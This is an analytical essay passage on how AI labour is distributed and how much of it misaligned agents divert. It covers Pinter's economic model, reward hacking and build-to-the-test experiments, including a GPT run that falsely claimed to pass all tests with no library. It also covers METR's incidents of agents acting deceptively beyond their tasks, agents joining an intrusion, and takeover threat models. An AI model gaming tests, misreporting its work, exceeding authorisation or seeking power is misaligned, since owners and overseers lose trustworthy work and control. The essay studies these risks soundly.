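| Machines do nine times as much as people | 37% | 37% | 26% |

Before there are any machines, the richest person directs 7.5% of all thinking despite having 40% of the wealth, because people keep most of their thinking for themselves. As the machine pool grows, the share of thinking each group directs moves towards its share of the wealth. The calculation holds wealth fixed, although owning machines could make the rich richer.

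Each of the ninety still directs more thinking than before, up from 0.87 of a brain to 2.9. This helps with a tax return or a medical question. It helps less in a court case or an election, where the outcome depends on how much thinking the other side can use.

Real spending won't follow wealth this closely. A billionaire may put their money into houses, and a company's managers direct labour that its shareholders pay for. The example also leaves out any labour that a government provides to everyone, which would be like giving each person the same number of extra brains.

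### What people use it for

AI usage looks very different depending on whether one counts messages or work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations and found that more than 70% of messages by mid-2025 were unrelated to paid work. People mostly wanted practical advice, information and help with writing. On that count, most AI labour serves the everyday purposes of ordinary people.

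Weighted by labour, the pool leans much more towards business and software than a count of messages suggests, because an agent that spends all night rewriting a program does far more work than a chatbot answering a request for a recipe. OpenAI reported that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

A growing part of AI labour goes to research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% did in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research in August, and acknowledgements also depend on how willing people are to admit to using it. Among US workers in general, one in five now delegates tasks to AI that they would otherwise have given to other people, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

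The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, values the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000 a day, so even colleagues direct very different amounts of AI labour.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher had agents doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Those workdays measure running time, so they aren't equivalent to 5.7 extra researchers. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The completion rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.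 OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

People still supplied most of the purposes and ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first stage of building a model, credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex.

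These agents were working to improve AI at the request of its developers. There are no comparable public figures on how much AI labour governments use or what they use it for.

### Harm to people who gave no instructions

An AI system that does exactly what its operator wants can still harm other people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on wider groups, including harm to people who had no say. Better engineering may solve the first problem, but the second involves a conflict between people, so they think it needs rules and institutions.

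Meta used about half of its AI computing power to recommend adverts and other content in mid-2025, according to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI. Suppose a social media recommendation system earns its owner $10 in total by keeping a million people up slightly too late, and each of them would have paid a cent to go to bed on time. The system is perfectly aligned with its owner but leaves the world $9,990 worse off.

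This problem resembles industrial pollution. Factories have dumped waste into rivers for centuries, and societies have responded with taxes, liability and regulation. Those tools will also work for many harms from AI, especially where an identifiable company does the damage. They work less well when the harm comes from a very large number of systems, each doing something harmless on its own. For example, suing one of ten thousand agents that together booked up a clinic's calendar would achieve very little.

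*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives some idea of how this can go wrong when resources are shared. It compared a team in which every user had their own agent with a single agent that served everybody, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI tokens that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get their fixes into a release before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients tried to get appointments at a fully booked clinic, and in the fourth, groups of friends placed a joint food order or booked a trip.

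The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the separate agents could send each other messages. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the maximum possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot also got another.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent |
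|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the food orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as for only a side dish, and the shared agent met it about twice as often as the separate agents. When agents sharing the token budget couldn't communicate, they achieved 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

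Selfishness explains less of this than one might expect. Many agents did nothing. As teams sharing the token budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the fraction of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had often ordered before the message arrived. Some agents were aggressive. Those running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank others' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. The group usually scored higher in runs where this happened, presumably because some agent was deciding which jobs to drop.

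The shared agent also had an unfair advantage, since it could read everybody's requests. Separate agents did as well or better once they had suitable instructions. Telling the clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and finish each booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. In the smaller groups sharing a token budget, adding a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first had a similar effect. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of Korinek and Balwit's point, that obedient agents can serve a group badly even when nobody means harm. Good rules can fix much of the problem, but outside an experiment somebody needs the authority to make them.

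### Growth that nobody chose

Competition can also steer AI labour away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, introduced in the first section, relies heavily on competition. A company that keeps people in jobs machines could do more cheaply loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies falls behind its rivals. As people earn a smaller share of the world's income, businesses have less reason to make what people want and more reason to sell to other businesses. This can happen even if nobody prefers the result, because at every step those who refuse to take part do worse than those who go along.

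AI development already shows some of this pressure. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. A laboratory that gave up agents for safety would expect to fall well behind one that kept them. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. A lot of machine labour thus goes into expanding and improving the supply of that labour.

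Still, people chose this growth, because investors paid for the data centres and customers buy the products. Competition has generally served people well when companies had to please customers. People with obedient AI advisers should also be better than ever at noticing when things are going wrong, and they could use those advisers to organise. The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that it seems to require billions of people with excellent advice to let their own influence decline.

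I think the objection works as long as people have votes, savings or shares that others have to take seriously. Good advice alone would not be enough. An honest adviser might tell the owner of a small firm that replacing the staff is bad for society, but that the firm will close if it keeps them. The owner needs a law that also binds competitors, and whether a government passes one depends on whether it still needs its citizens.

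*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the danger from AI to the resource curse. A state that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people's health and education, since its income doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still looks after its citizens. This suggests that countries can avoid the curse if they settle who benefits before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its people to do most of its work, and a country that had automated nearly everything would not.

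### A few people directing most of the labour

Even without harm to bystanders or pressure from competitors, a small group could direct most of the pool towards its own purposes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a danger separate from a takeover by AI itself. Obedient machines could remove the need for soldiers and officials who might refuse an order (see the first section). They could also do the planning, which used to require confiding in many people.

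The scale would be new. A company that ran a tenth of the agents in Li's estimate would have as many working hours as 14 million to 72 million full-time employees, or 7 to 34 times Walmart's workforce. Unlike Walmart's employees, who spend most of their waking hours on their own affairs and can tell a journalist what they have seen, obedient agents would do these things only if someone told them to.

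Ownership of the pool is now more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest AI developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 12 million to 16 million in operation. Those five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the pool, and OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about 10% to 15%. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for video, biology and robotics probably account for most of the rest.

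These numbers support the main objection, that suppliers compete. No single company has a majority, and a customer who dislikes one can go to another. Developers also release some models for anyone to run, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reported that the best of these were only about four months behind the best closed models. Someone planning to seize power would face rivals with almost equally good systems.

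Competition might not last, though. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that if the two started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would use about 80% within five years. It offers this as a naive illustration, since the data centres needed could become unaffordable before then. Freely available models also offer limited protection against this concentration, because running millions of agents still takes chips, and a few companies can decide who gets to rent them.

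Some remedies for the other problems would make this one worse. The shared agent in *Worse Together* did well partly because it could rank everyone's jobs and drop the least important. If one system did this for a whole economy, whoever wrote its instructions would decide whose work went undone. The Forethought paper recommends spreading data centres and access to the best models across many parties and democratic countries. That would make it harder for one group to take control, but more parties would have to agree before they could restrain a race.

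## How much labour AI agents divert to aims nobody gave them

AI agents sometimes use their owners' resources for things their owners never asked for. A coding agent might spend an hour making a broken program pass its tests when the owner wanted a program that works. Grace's guess that agents would keep half of their labour for their own goals used a made-up number. Since then an economist has modelled what might limit such diversion, and several groups have tested how often it happens in real systems.

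### A model of diversion

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements asks whether market forces can limit diversion. Each firm in his model owns an amount *A* of AI capacity and hands it to an agent. The agent puts *a* into useful work and *b* into something the firm did not authorise, so *a* + *b* = *A*. The firm then hires people to work alongside the AI. Pinter assumes the firm knows the agent's goals but can't control how it uses the capacity.

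The agent cares about the firm's profit, but it also cares about a proxy score, which measures apparent success. The score might be the number of tests a program passes, whether or not the program works. The agent chooses *b* to make this sum as large as possible:

*J* = *m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* × log(1 + *b*/*b₀*)

Here Π(*A* − *b*) is the firm's profit when the agent leaves *A* − *b* for useful work, and *m* is the fraction of that profit the owner can expect to keep, given the chance of a disaster that hits every firm at once. The proxy weight *ψ* is how much the agent values its score. Each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before, and once the agent has diverted *b₀*, another unit adds half as much as the first did.

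The agent keeps diverting until another unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score:

*m* × Π′(*a*) = *ψ* / (*b₀* + *b*)

Π′(*a*) is the extra profit from a little more useful work. Once wages have adjusted, it equals *γ* × *T* × *a*^(*γ*−1). *T* reflects the size and productivity of the human workforce, and *γ* is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work rises by 1%.

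An agent can therefore be misaligned and still divert nothing. If nobody diverts, Pinter's disaster cannot happen, so *m* is 1. The first unit of diversion would then add *ψ*/*b₀* to the score and cost *γ* × *T* × *A*^(*γ*−1) in profit. The agent leaves all its capacity in useful work if the cost is at least as large as the gain, which means

*ψ* ≤ *γ* × *T* × *b₀* × *A*^(*γ*−1)

In Pinter's main example, *A* and *T* are 1, *γ* is 0.2 and *b₀* is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.020. An agent with a proxy weight of 0.015 places some value on a higher score, but it achieves more of what it values by doing its job.

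This good behaviour depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its values. If every firm gave its agent twice as much capacity, with the same workforce and the same scoring rule, the threshold would fall to 0.0115. The agent with a weight of 0.015 would start diverting labour, though its goals had not changed. The extra capacity makes each unit of useful work less valuable, so the agent gives up less by diverting one.

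### What prices do, and what risk undoes

The same effect restrains agents that have already begun to divert, because useful AI work becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. If agents everywhere halved their useful work, then with Pinter's numbers the profit from one more unit would rise by 59% if wages stayed the same. But firms with less AI work also want fewer employees, so wages would fall by 13%. Lower wages would make the remaining AI work more profitable, bringing the total rise to 74%. Pinter calls this price discipline.

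Diversion is still harmful despite the discipline, because output, wages and total profit all fall. Only the profit from the next unit of useful work rises. Most of the effect in this example comes from scarcity within each firm, and the labour market adds a smaller part.

A second force pushes the other way. One firm's agent can damage systems that other firms rely on, so Pinter assumes that total diversion *X* across the economy raises the probability *q* of a loss that hits everyone:

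*q* = 1 − *e*^(−*ξX*)

The parameter *ξ* sets how dangerous diversion is. If the loss occurs, which has probability *q*, people keep only a fraction *ρ* of their income, so an owner can expect to keep a fraction *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq* of profit.

A disaster reduces profit but not the proxy score. A coding agent is credited for passing a test today, even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's revenue from the software. When other agents divert more labour, the risk of disaster rises, so working for profit has a lower expected return relative to working for the score. Each agent then diverts more, which raises the risk again. If a disaster cut the score by the same proportion as profit, this feedback would disappear, although diversion would still be dangerous.

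### Three outcomes from the same agents

In Pinter's example, the proxy weight is 0.023, slightly above the threshold. He sets *ξ* at 5 and *ρ* at 0.01, so diversion is very dangerous and the common loss destroys 99% of income. This economy has three equilibria, which are levels of diversion at which every agent's expectations about the others are correct. The other columns follow from his inputs.

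| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Profit the owner can expect to keep | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 66% |

The agents have the same goals in all three rows and differ only in what they expect of each other. An agent that expects others to divert 3% of their capacity thinks its firm will probably keep its profit, so it mostly does its job. An agent that expects others to divert 87% thinks nearly all the profit will vanish whatever it does, so it might as well collect its score. When all agents reason this way, they create the high risk that each expected. No single agent can prevent this, because each is too small to affect the total.

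The middle equilibrium is unlikely to last. With Pinter's numbers, agents who expect the others to divert 40% do best by diverting 42%. If they then expect 42%, they choose 44%, and so on until they reach 87%. If they start by expecting 30%, they choose 28%, then 26%, and eventually settle at 3%. Pinter points out that this is one way of updating expectations, and that he doesn't model how a real economy would move between equilibria.

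Expectations also make the threshold result less reassuring. When the proxy weight is between about 0.0167 and 0.020, zero diversion is an equilibrium, but there are also two equilibria with a lot of diversion. Above about 0.0272, only the high-diversion equilibrium remains. If agents' proxy weight rose slowly past that point, diversion would jump from about 15% of capacity to about 90%.

These results depend on the size of the common loss. If it destroyed half of income instead of 99%, the otherwise unchanged example would meet Pinter's test for a single equilibrium, and agents would divert about 2% of their labour. The 87% outcome therefore requires the economy to nearly collapse and agents to foresee it.

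### Adding more capacity

Pinter finds that firms in a one-sector economy buy too much AI capacity because agents divert part of any new capacity. Each firm accounts for its own agent's diversion but ignores that wages and common risk rise when all firms expand, and that both encourage diversion elsewhere. In one numerical example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, while 0.86 units would be best for people.

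With two sectors, adding capacity to one can reduce total diversion. In one example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and agents that make consumer devices divert 0.25%. An extra unit of capacity in software raises total diversion by 0.63 units, while an extra unit in devices lowers it by 0.02 units. More devices make software relatively scarce, so its price rises and software agents return some capacity to useful work. This reduction disappears if customers can easily replace software with devices.

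Automation has a similarly mixed effect. When Pinter lowers the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55%, diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6% because useful AI work earns more, but wages also fall by 11%. The drop in diversion could disappear if automation also led firms to install more AI.

### Asking AI models for the numbers

To get a sense of realistic values, Pinter collected three responses each from GPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini, though he could not verify exactly which versions had answered. He asked about an imaginary British economy of 10,000 identical software firms, each using the same coding agent for 1,000 hours a year. The models estimated how much capacity the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

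Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1.01% and 6.63% of capacity, or roughly 100,000 to 660,000 of the 10 million hours. They also imply a chance of a common loss between 0.10% and 1.33%. Each of the twelve sets of answers gives a single equilibrium. The diverted shares are measured in labour and are far below Grace's 50%.

These figures are not measurements, however. The models observed no firms, and most of the diversion in the results came from the amounts they supplied. When Claude's first response put diversion without common risk at 2%, Pinter's equations returned 2.011%. Across all twelve responses, adding the risk raised diversion by at most 0.126 percentage points. The exercise shows that modest guesses about risk don't set off the feedback, but it doesn't test whether those guesses are right.

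The twelve responses also represent fewer than twelve independent opinions. All six from Claude and GPT imply diversion of 1.0% to 2.1%, and all six from Gemini and Grok imply 4.0% to 6.7%. Asking the same model again mostly produced the same answer. The models also estimated different things, since some counted an agent that manipulated tests inside its own firm and others based their estimates on actions that affected shared systems.

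Pinter also reports 36 scenarios that the models supplied besides their central estimates, some of them more alarming. In one, the agents divert about 32% of capacity, with a 68% chance of a common loss. In another, they divert about 62%, with an 83% chance. Pinter also produced three equilibria, with diversion of 0%, 8.5% and 28%, by combining values from within the ranges that one response gave. No model had proposed that combination, and the survey gives no indication of how likely it is.

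### What holds the agents back

No agent in Pinter's main model diverts all of its capacity, even in the worst equilibrium, because the model assumes that firms can't produce anything without AI. The marginal value of useful AI work therefore rises without limit as the amount of that work approaches zero. A real firm could often rely on its staff instead, and its agent might then lose little by giving up useful work altogether. When Pinter lets a firm's profit rise in proportion to useful AI work, an agent facing given prices and risks aims to divert a fixed amount of capacity, and it diverts everything if it has less than that.

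The agents also have to care about profit. Pinter suggests that an agent might do so because the firm's revenue pays for its computing power. An agent that cared only about its score would divert all its labour, however valuable its useful work became. For the price mechanism to work, the agent must also know what useful work is worth and respond when wages or risks change. A coding agent that games a test probably doesn't take the market for software engineers into account. Firms might also limit diversion by replacing agents that lose them money, but this limit would depend on the owners' choices rather than the agents' calculations.

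A more important omission for the question of dominance is that agents in the model can't use diverted labour to gain power. The agent turns it into a score, and the next period starts afresh. AI capacity does build up in the long-run version of the model, but households own it. An agent that could use an hour of diverted work to earn money, copy itself or get access to more computers would have more labour to divert later. It might also behave perfectly for a long time if good behaviour brought it wider access, so a low rate of diversion today would be poor evidence about its plans.

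Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. In Pinter's model, owners must accept a fixed reward rule, whereas real developers can change what they reward, inspect the work, retrain a system or stop using it. Pinter relaxes this assumption by letting owners pay for verification that makes the proxy score less attractive to the agent. Spending more on verification doesn't always leave people better off, but moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does, because agents then divert less labour without any loss of useful output.

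In the baseline, each agent also acts alone and takes wages and risk as given. Pinter separately considers a common controller directing the agents of many firms.

### Agents that build to the test

Research on real systems has mostly studied reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) documented agents exploiting their evaluations in a controlled coding environment. Pinter cites this work as a reason to include a proxy score, but does not use it to estimate what share of their labour agents divert.

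An experiment at Microsoft closely resembles his software example. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table in a different programming framework. The result had to be a library, a set of parts other programmers could reuse. They scored it with 222 tests of how the table behaved on screen. The tests ran on a demonstration page, so an agent could pass them by putting all the working code in that page and leaving the library empty or unused.

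In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests and built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests as they worked, and 11 runs passed at least 221 of the 222 tests. But in seven of the 12 (two of Claude's six and five of GPT's six), at least one of four main functions worked only in the demonstration. One GPT run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and reported that it had implemented the table and passed all 222 tests.

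To check this, the researchers disabled the library functions that the demonstration seemed to bypass. The tests still passed in all 12 cases. When they disabled functions in libraries that the demonstration did use, many tests failed.

Seven of the 12 runs failed, or 58%. Counting the four functions in each run separately gives 20 failures out of 48, or 42%. Neither figure is a share of labour, because an agent may have spent most of a failed run on work that the owner could use, or written the same function twice and wasted half its effort.

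It's also debatable whether this is diversion. Ma and colleagues say that the agents were not cheating, because the tests were genuine and the agents never saw the test code. Under one set of instructions, the agents had to keep working until they had passed the tests and covered the rest of the task. But the owner had asked for a reusable library in every run, and the agents put some of their labour into raising their test score instead. That fits Pinter's definition whatever the agents' motives were.

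The instructions seemed to affect how often the problem occurred, which counts against treating the reward rule as fixed. When the prompt described the tests as an aid and not the goal, none of Claude's three runs had the problem, compared with two of three under looser wording. GPT's results changed less, from all three runs under the looser prompt to two of three under the stricter one. With only three runs in each group, these differences could easily be luck.

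In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem across 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system. They gave agents one set of tests and kept back a second set that combined the same features as a real user might. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps between the two scores. The gap measures tests passed rather than labour, and it includes honest mistakes, because a programmer who tries hard to build the right thing can still fail a test they haven't seen.

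### Agents that get stuck

Models seem to make more deliberate attempts to find existing answers when tasks are harder. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult programming problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model still looked for answers instead of working them out. Such attempts were rare on the easier problems, and more models tended to try on harder ones. Some models recognised that they were being tested and carried on anyway.

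Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke attempts, then recorded which models made one on which tasks. The results therefore show that the behaviour is common among models, but not that it takes up much of their working time. Gui regards it as a shortcut that models learn in training environments where answers have leaked, rather than a sign of intelligence.

The pattern fits Pinter's account, in which an agent compares the score it could gain by diverting labour with what another hour of honest work would achieve. That hour would finish an easy task but may achieve nothing on a task where the agent is stuck. An agent with a fixed proxy weight would then behave well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, so its record on routine work would be a poor guide to its behaviour at the limit of its ability.

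Tests with impossible tasks are an extreme case. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0%, or 37.5% with the same instruction. These figures are shares of tasks, not of labour, and the rates on ordinary work should be much lower because no honest method could succeed on these problems.

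Prompts that discourage hacking don't always reduce it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's hacking rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with such a prompt, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

### Unauthorised actions in use

Monitoring of ordinary use gives far lower numbers. In a report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts one kind of unauthorised action at fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single model response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If each task took 500 completions and no task contained more than one such action, a rate of 0.01% would mean that 5% of tasks contained one. If the actions were clustered, far fewer tasks would be affected. The share of labour diverted also depends on the length of each completion.

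The purpose of the labour matters as much as the rate. Anthropic says these actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. Its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. However, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated low in severity. *Reward Hacking* also reports no sign of unexpected coherent goals in Mythos Preview.

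This makes a large difference to Grace's sum. An agent that fakes a test result wastes its owner's money, but it isn't working towards a future in which people lose control. Most of the misbehaviour researchers have found so far would add to diverted labour but not directly to the labour that serves bad futures. Monitoring could still miss an agent that hid its aims well.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 more serious cases, in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and acted deceptively. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There is no total number of tasks to divide by, so we can't tell from the list how common such incidents are, though even one could matter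 if it did enough damage.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that much of the activity of about 1,200 agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation went into beating the grading system, and that about 700 of them took part in an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Those 700 are 58% of the group but less than 4% of all the agents in the evaluation, since tens of thousands were running, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Neither percentage measures how much labour went into the intrusion, because an agent that joined in for ten minutes counts as much as one that did nothing else.

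### From tasks to labour

Converting any of these rates into a share of labour requires knowing how long the agents spent on each activity. Suppose an agent spends 195 hours on 100 tasks, of which 95 take an hour each and five take 20 hours each. It gets stuck on two of the long ones and spends the last five hours of each faking a solution. It has hacked 2% of its tasks and diverted about 5% of its labour. If it fakes each solution in six minutes instead, it has still hacked 2% of its tasks but diverted only about 0.1% of its labour.

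In both cases the owner lost 40 hours of the agent's labour, or 21% of the total, to two tasks that produced nothing the owner wanted. The agent spent most of those hours on honest attempts that failed, which Pinter doesn't count as diversion. Reward hacking can even reduce the labour an agent uses, because faking a result is often quicker than achieving it.

A direct measurement would track how agents spend their labour. *Athanor* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out research on training AI models, does this kind of accounting, though it wasn't looking for diversion. Its research campaign had 3,315 hours of chip time available. Training took 54% of it, generating text for use in training took 17%, evaluation took 22%, and 7% went unused. The agents' sessions totalled about 416 hours, but the agents worked for only 9% of that time, or about 37 hours, and spent most of the rest waiting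 for their jobs to finish.

An agent's running time can therefore overstate how much thinking it does by more than tenfold. The chips that these agents directed also cost about ten times as much as the agents' own thinking. An agent in this position could divert far more resources by altering one training job than by spending its own thinking on other aims, and a study of only the agent's written output might miss the change.

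Someone could extend such accounts to cover diversion by checking each job against what the owner asked for. But a log records what a job does, such as training or evaluation, and a correctly labelled job can still serve an aim the owner never gave. Careless diversion would be easy to find this way, but finding diversion by an agent that chose misleading labels would require inspecting the work itself.

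## From a share of the labour to a share of the outcome

A misaligned system that directs 1% of the world's cognitive labour towards its own goals could end up with 1% of the influence over the future, almost none, or all of it. The result depends on how labour turns into influence and on what other resources each side has.

### When 1% of the resources yields 1% of the future

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* describes a game in which a player's share of the outcome can match its share of the labour. Each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a prize among the players in non-negative shares that add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if players swapped actions, they would swap shares too. The division can also depend on a fact that nobody controls or knows for certain, such as how much ore is on the Moon.

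Suppose the players are one AI system and 99 groups of people, all with equal resources. The AI has some method for choosing its action, which may involve chance. If each group independently uses the same method, nothing distinguishes the 100 players, so they all have the same expected share. Since the shares add up to 100%, each player's expected share is 1%, and the groups' combined expected share is 99%.

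A cleverer method wouldn't help the AI, because the groups would use it too. The groups don't need a secret plan, which matters because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But they do need to know the AI's method and be able to use it. Copying its exact actions may be useless. For example, if the AI builds a solar farm in the Sahara, a group with land in Norway needs the reasoning behind the solar farm rather than its blueprint. Taylor says it isn't obvious how to copy a method in this sense.

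The 1% is also an average, so if a single winner takes everything, it means the AI has a 1% chance of getting the whole future.

Smaller majorities have a weaker guarantee. A coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize. With 60% of the players, it can therefore count on only half. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize. Two players working together can pick different colours. The other three then get half the prize if they split two to one between the colours, and nothing if they all pick the same one.

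Other games reward large coalitions for coordinating. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and everyone who named the most popular number gets an equal part of the prize. If the 99 groups secretly agree on a random number, the AI has one chance in a thousand of guessing it, and even if it guesses correctly, it gets only 1% of the prize.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies Taylor's argument to the real world. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is power, such as money or technology, that can serve many goals. People need flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. For example, if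 an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an equally capable AI that works for people can trade in the same way and give them the profits.

Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might not be able to get equally capable AI help. If every very capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else. The problem would be milder, but would still matter, if people could trust only weaker systems, because each hour of their machine labour would achieve less.

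Human values may also be harder to serve than an AI's goals, partly because they change. A 16th-century noble with precise wishes for the 21st century had no reliable way to carry them out. Christiano worries less about this kind of change, because later generations may be wiser. Institutions can also drift if organisations that chase short-term targets outcompete those that pursue what people care about. And agents whose goals are easy to write down may find it easier to agree on a joint plan.

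People also want many things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on gaining that influence, while people spend a tenth of their 99%. The AI then contributes 1 part in 10.9 of the total effort to gain influence, or about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could partly offset, for example by taxing savers. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has debated the assumption with him at length, replies that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the value of the universe.

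People are easier to threaten than software in some ways. An engineered plague could kill them without harming an AI, although the AI would need power stations and chip factories that people could attack. If an AI does whatever a particular person wants, an opponent can also redirect it by changing that person's mind, which would not work on an AI with fixed goals. People could protect themselves by avoiding outside contact, but few would want to live like that. Some values may also be easier to promote than others. If a slogan like "maximise the complexity of the universe" were very persuasive, people with subtler values could not use it to promote their own.

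The last group of failures arises because the prize in the real world isn't a fixed size. An agent with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. People with the other 99% can't credibly make the same threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out. An agent that cares little whether the world survives can also use dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano thinks this recklessness is a smaller problem than deliberate attempts to kill everyone, since causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than doing it by accident. He also mentions that civilisations might have influence through simulations, but sees no particular reason this would break the assumption.

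The AI's chance of winning by surprise attack depends heavily on whether people would copy its strategy. If any of the 100 players could destroy all the others, and each was equally likely to strike first, the AI would have only a 1% chance of winning. But the other 99 players are groups of people, who would not want to destroy each other. If they all hold back and the AI attacks, it wins every time. Their best protection would be to find the AI and stop it, which they can't do if they don't know it exists.

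Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He adds that a large majority can often forbid what a minority is doing instead of matching it. Some readers of his list have concluded that the assumption is simply false. It seems most reliable for ordinary ways of gathering resources, such as trade and investment, and least reliable for threats. This limitation is serious because a single successful threat could settle the outcome.

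### Can an obedient AI plan as well as a disobedient one?

Dai's main objection concerns AI systems that are on people's side. Christiano wants such systems to respect what their users want in the near term, including staying in control. Dai points out that users make mistakes, and that an AI which respects those mistakes will lose to one that plans decades ahead without asking anybody. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may see that your opponent is getting into better positions, but you can't stop it unless you let your own program choose the moves.

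Christiano answers that Dai has too narrow an idea of what the user wants. The instruction would be something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", rather than "start a car company". If the user would agree, after thinking about it, that rival systems were gathering more useful resources, a helpful AI would gather those as well. It could use the same kind of reasoning as its rivals from the start, so it wouldn't need to watch and imitate them.

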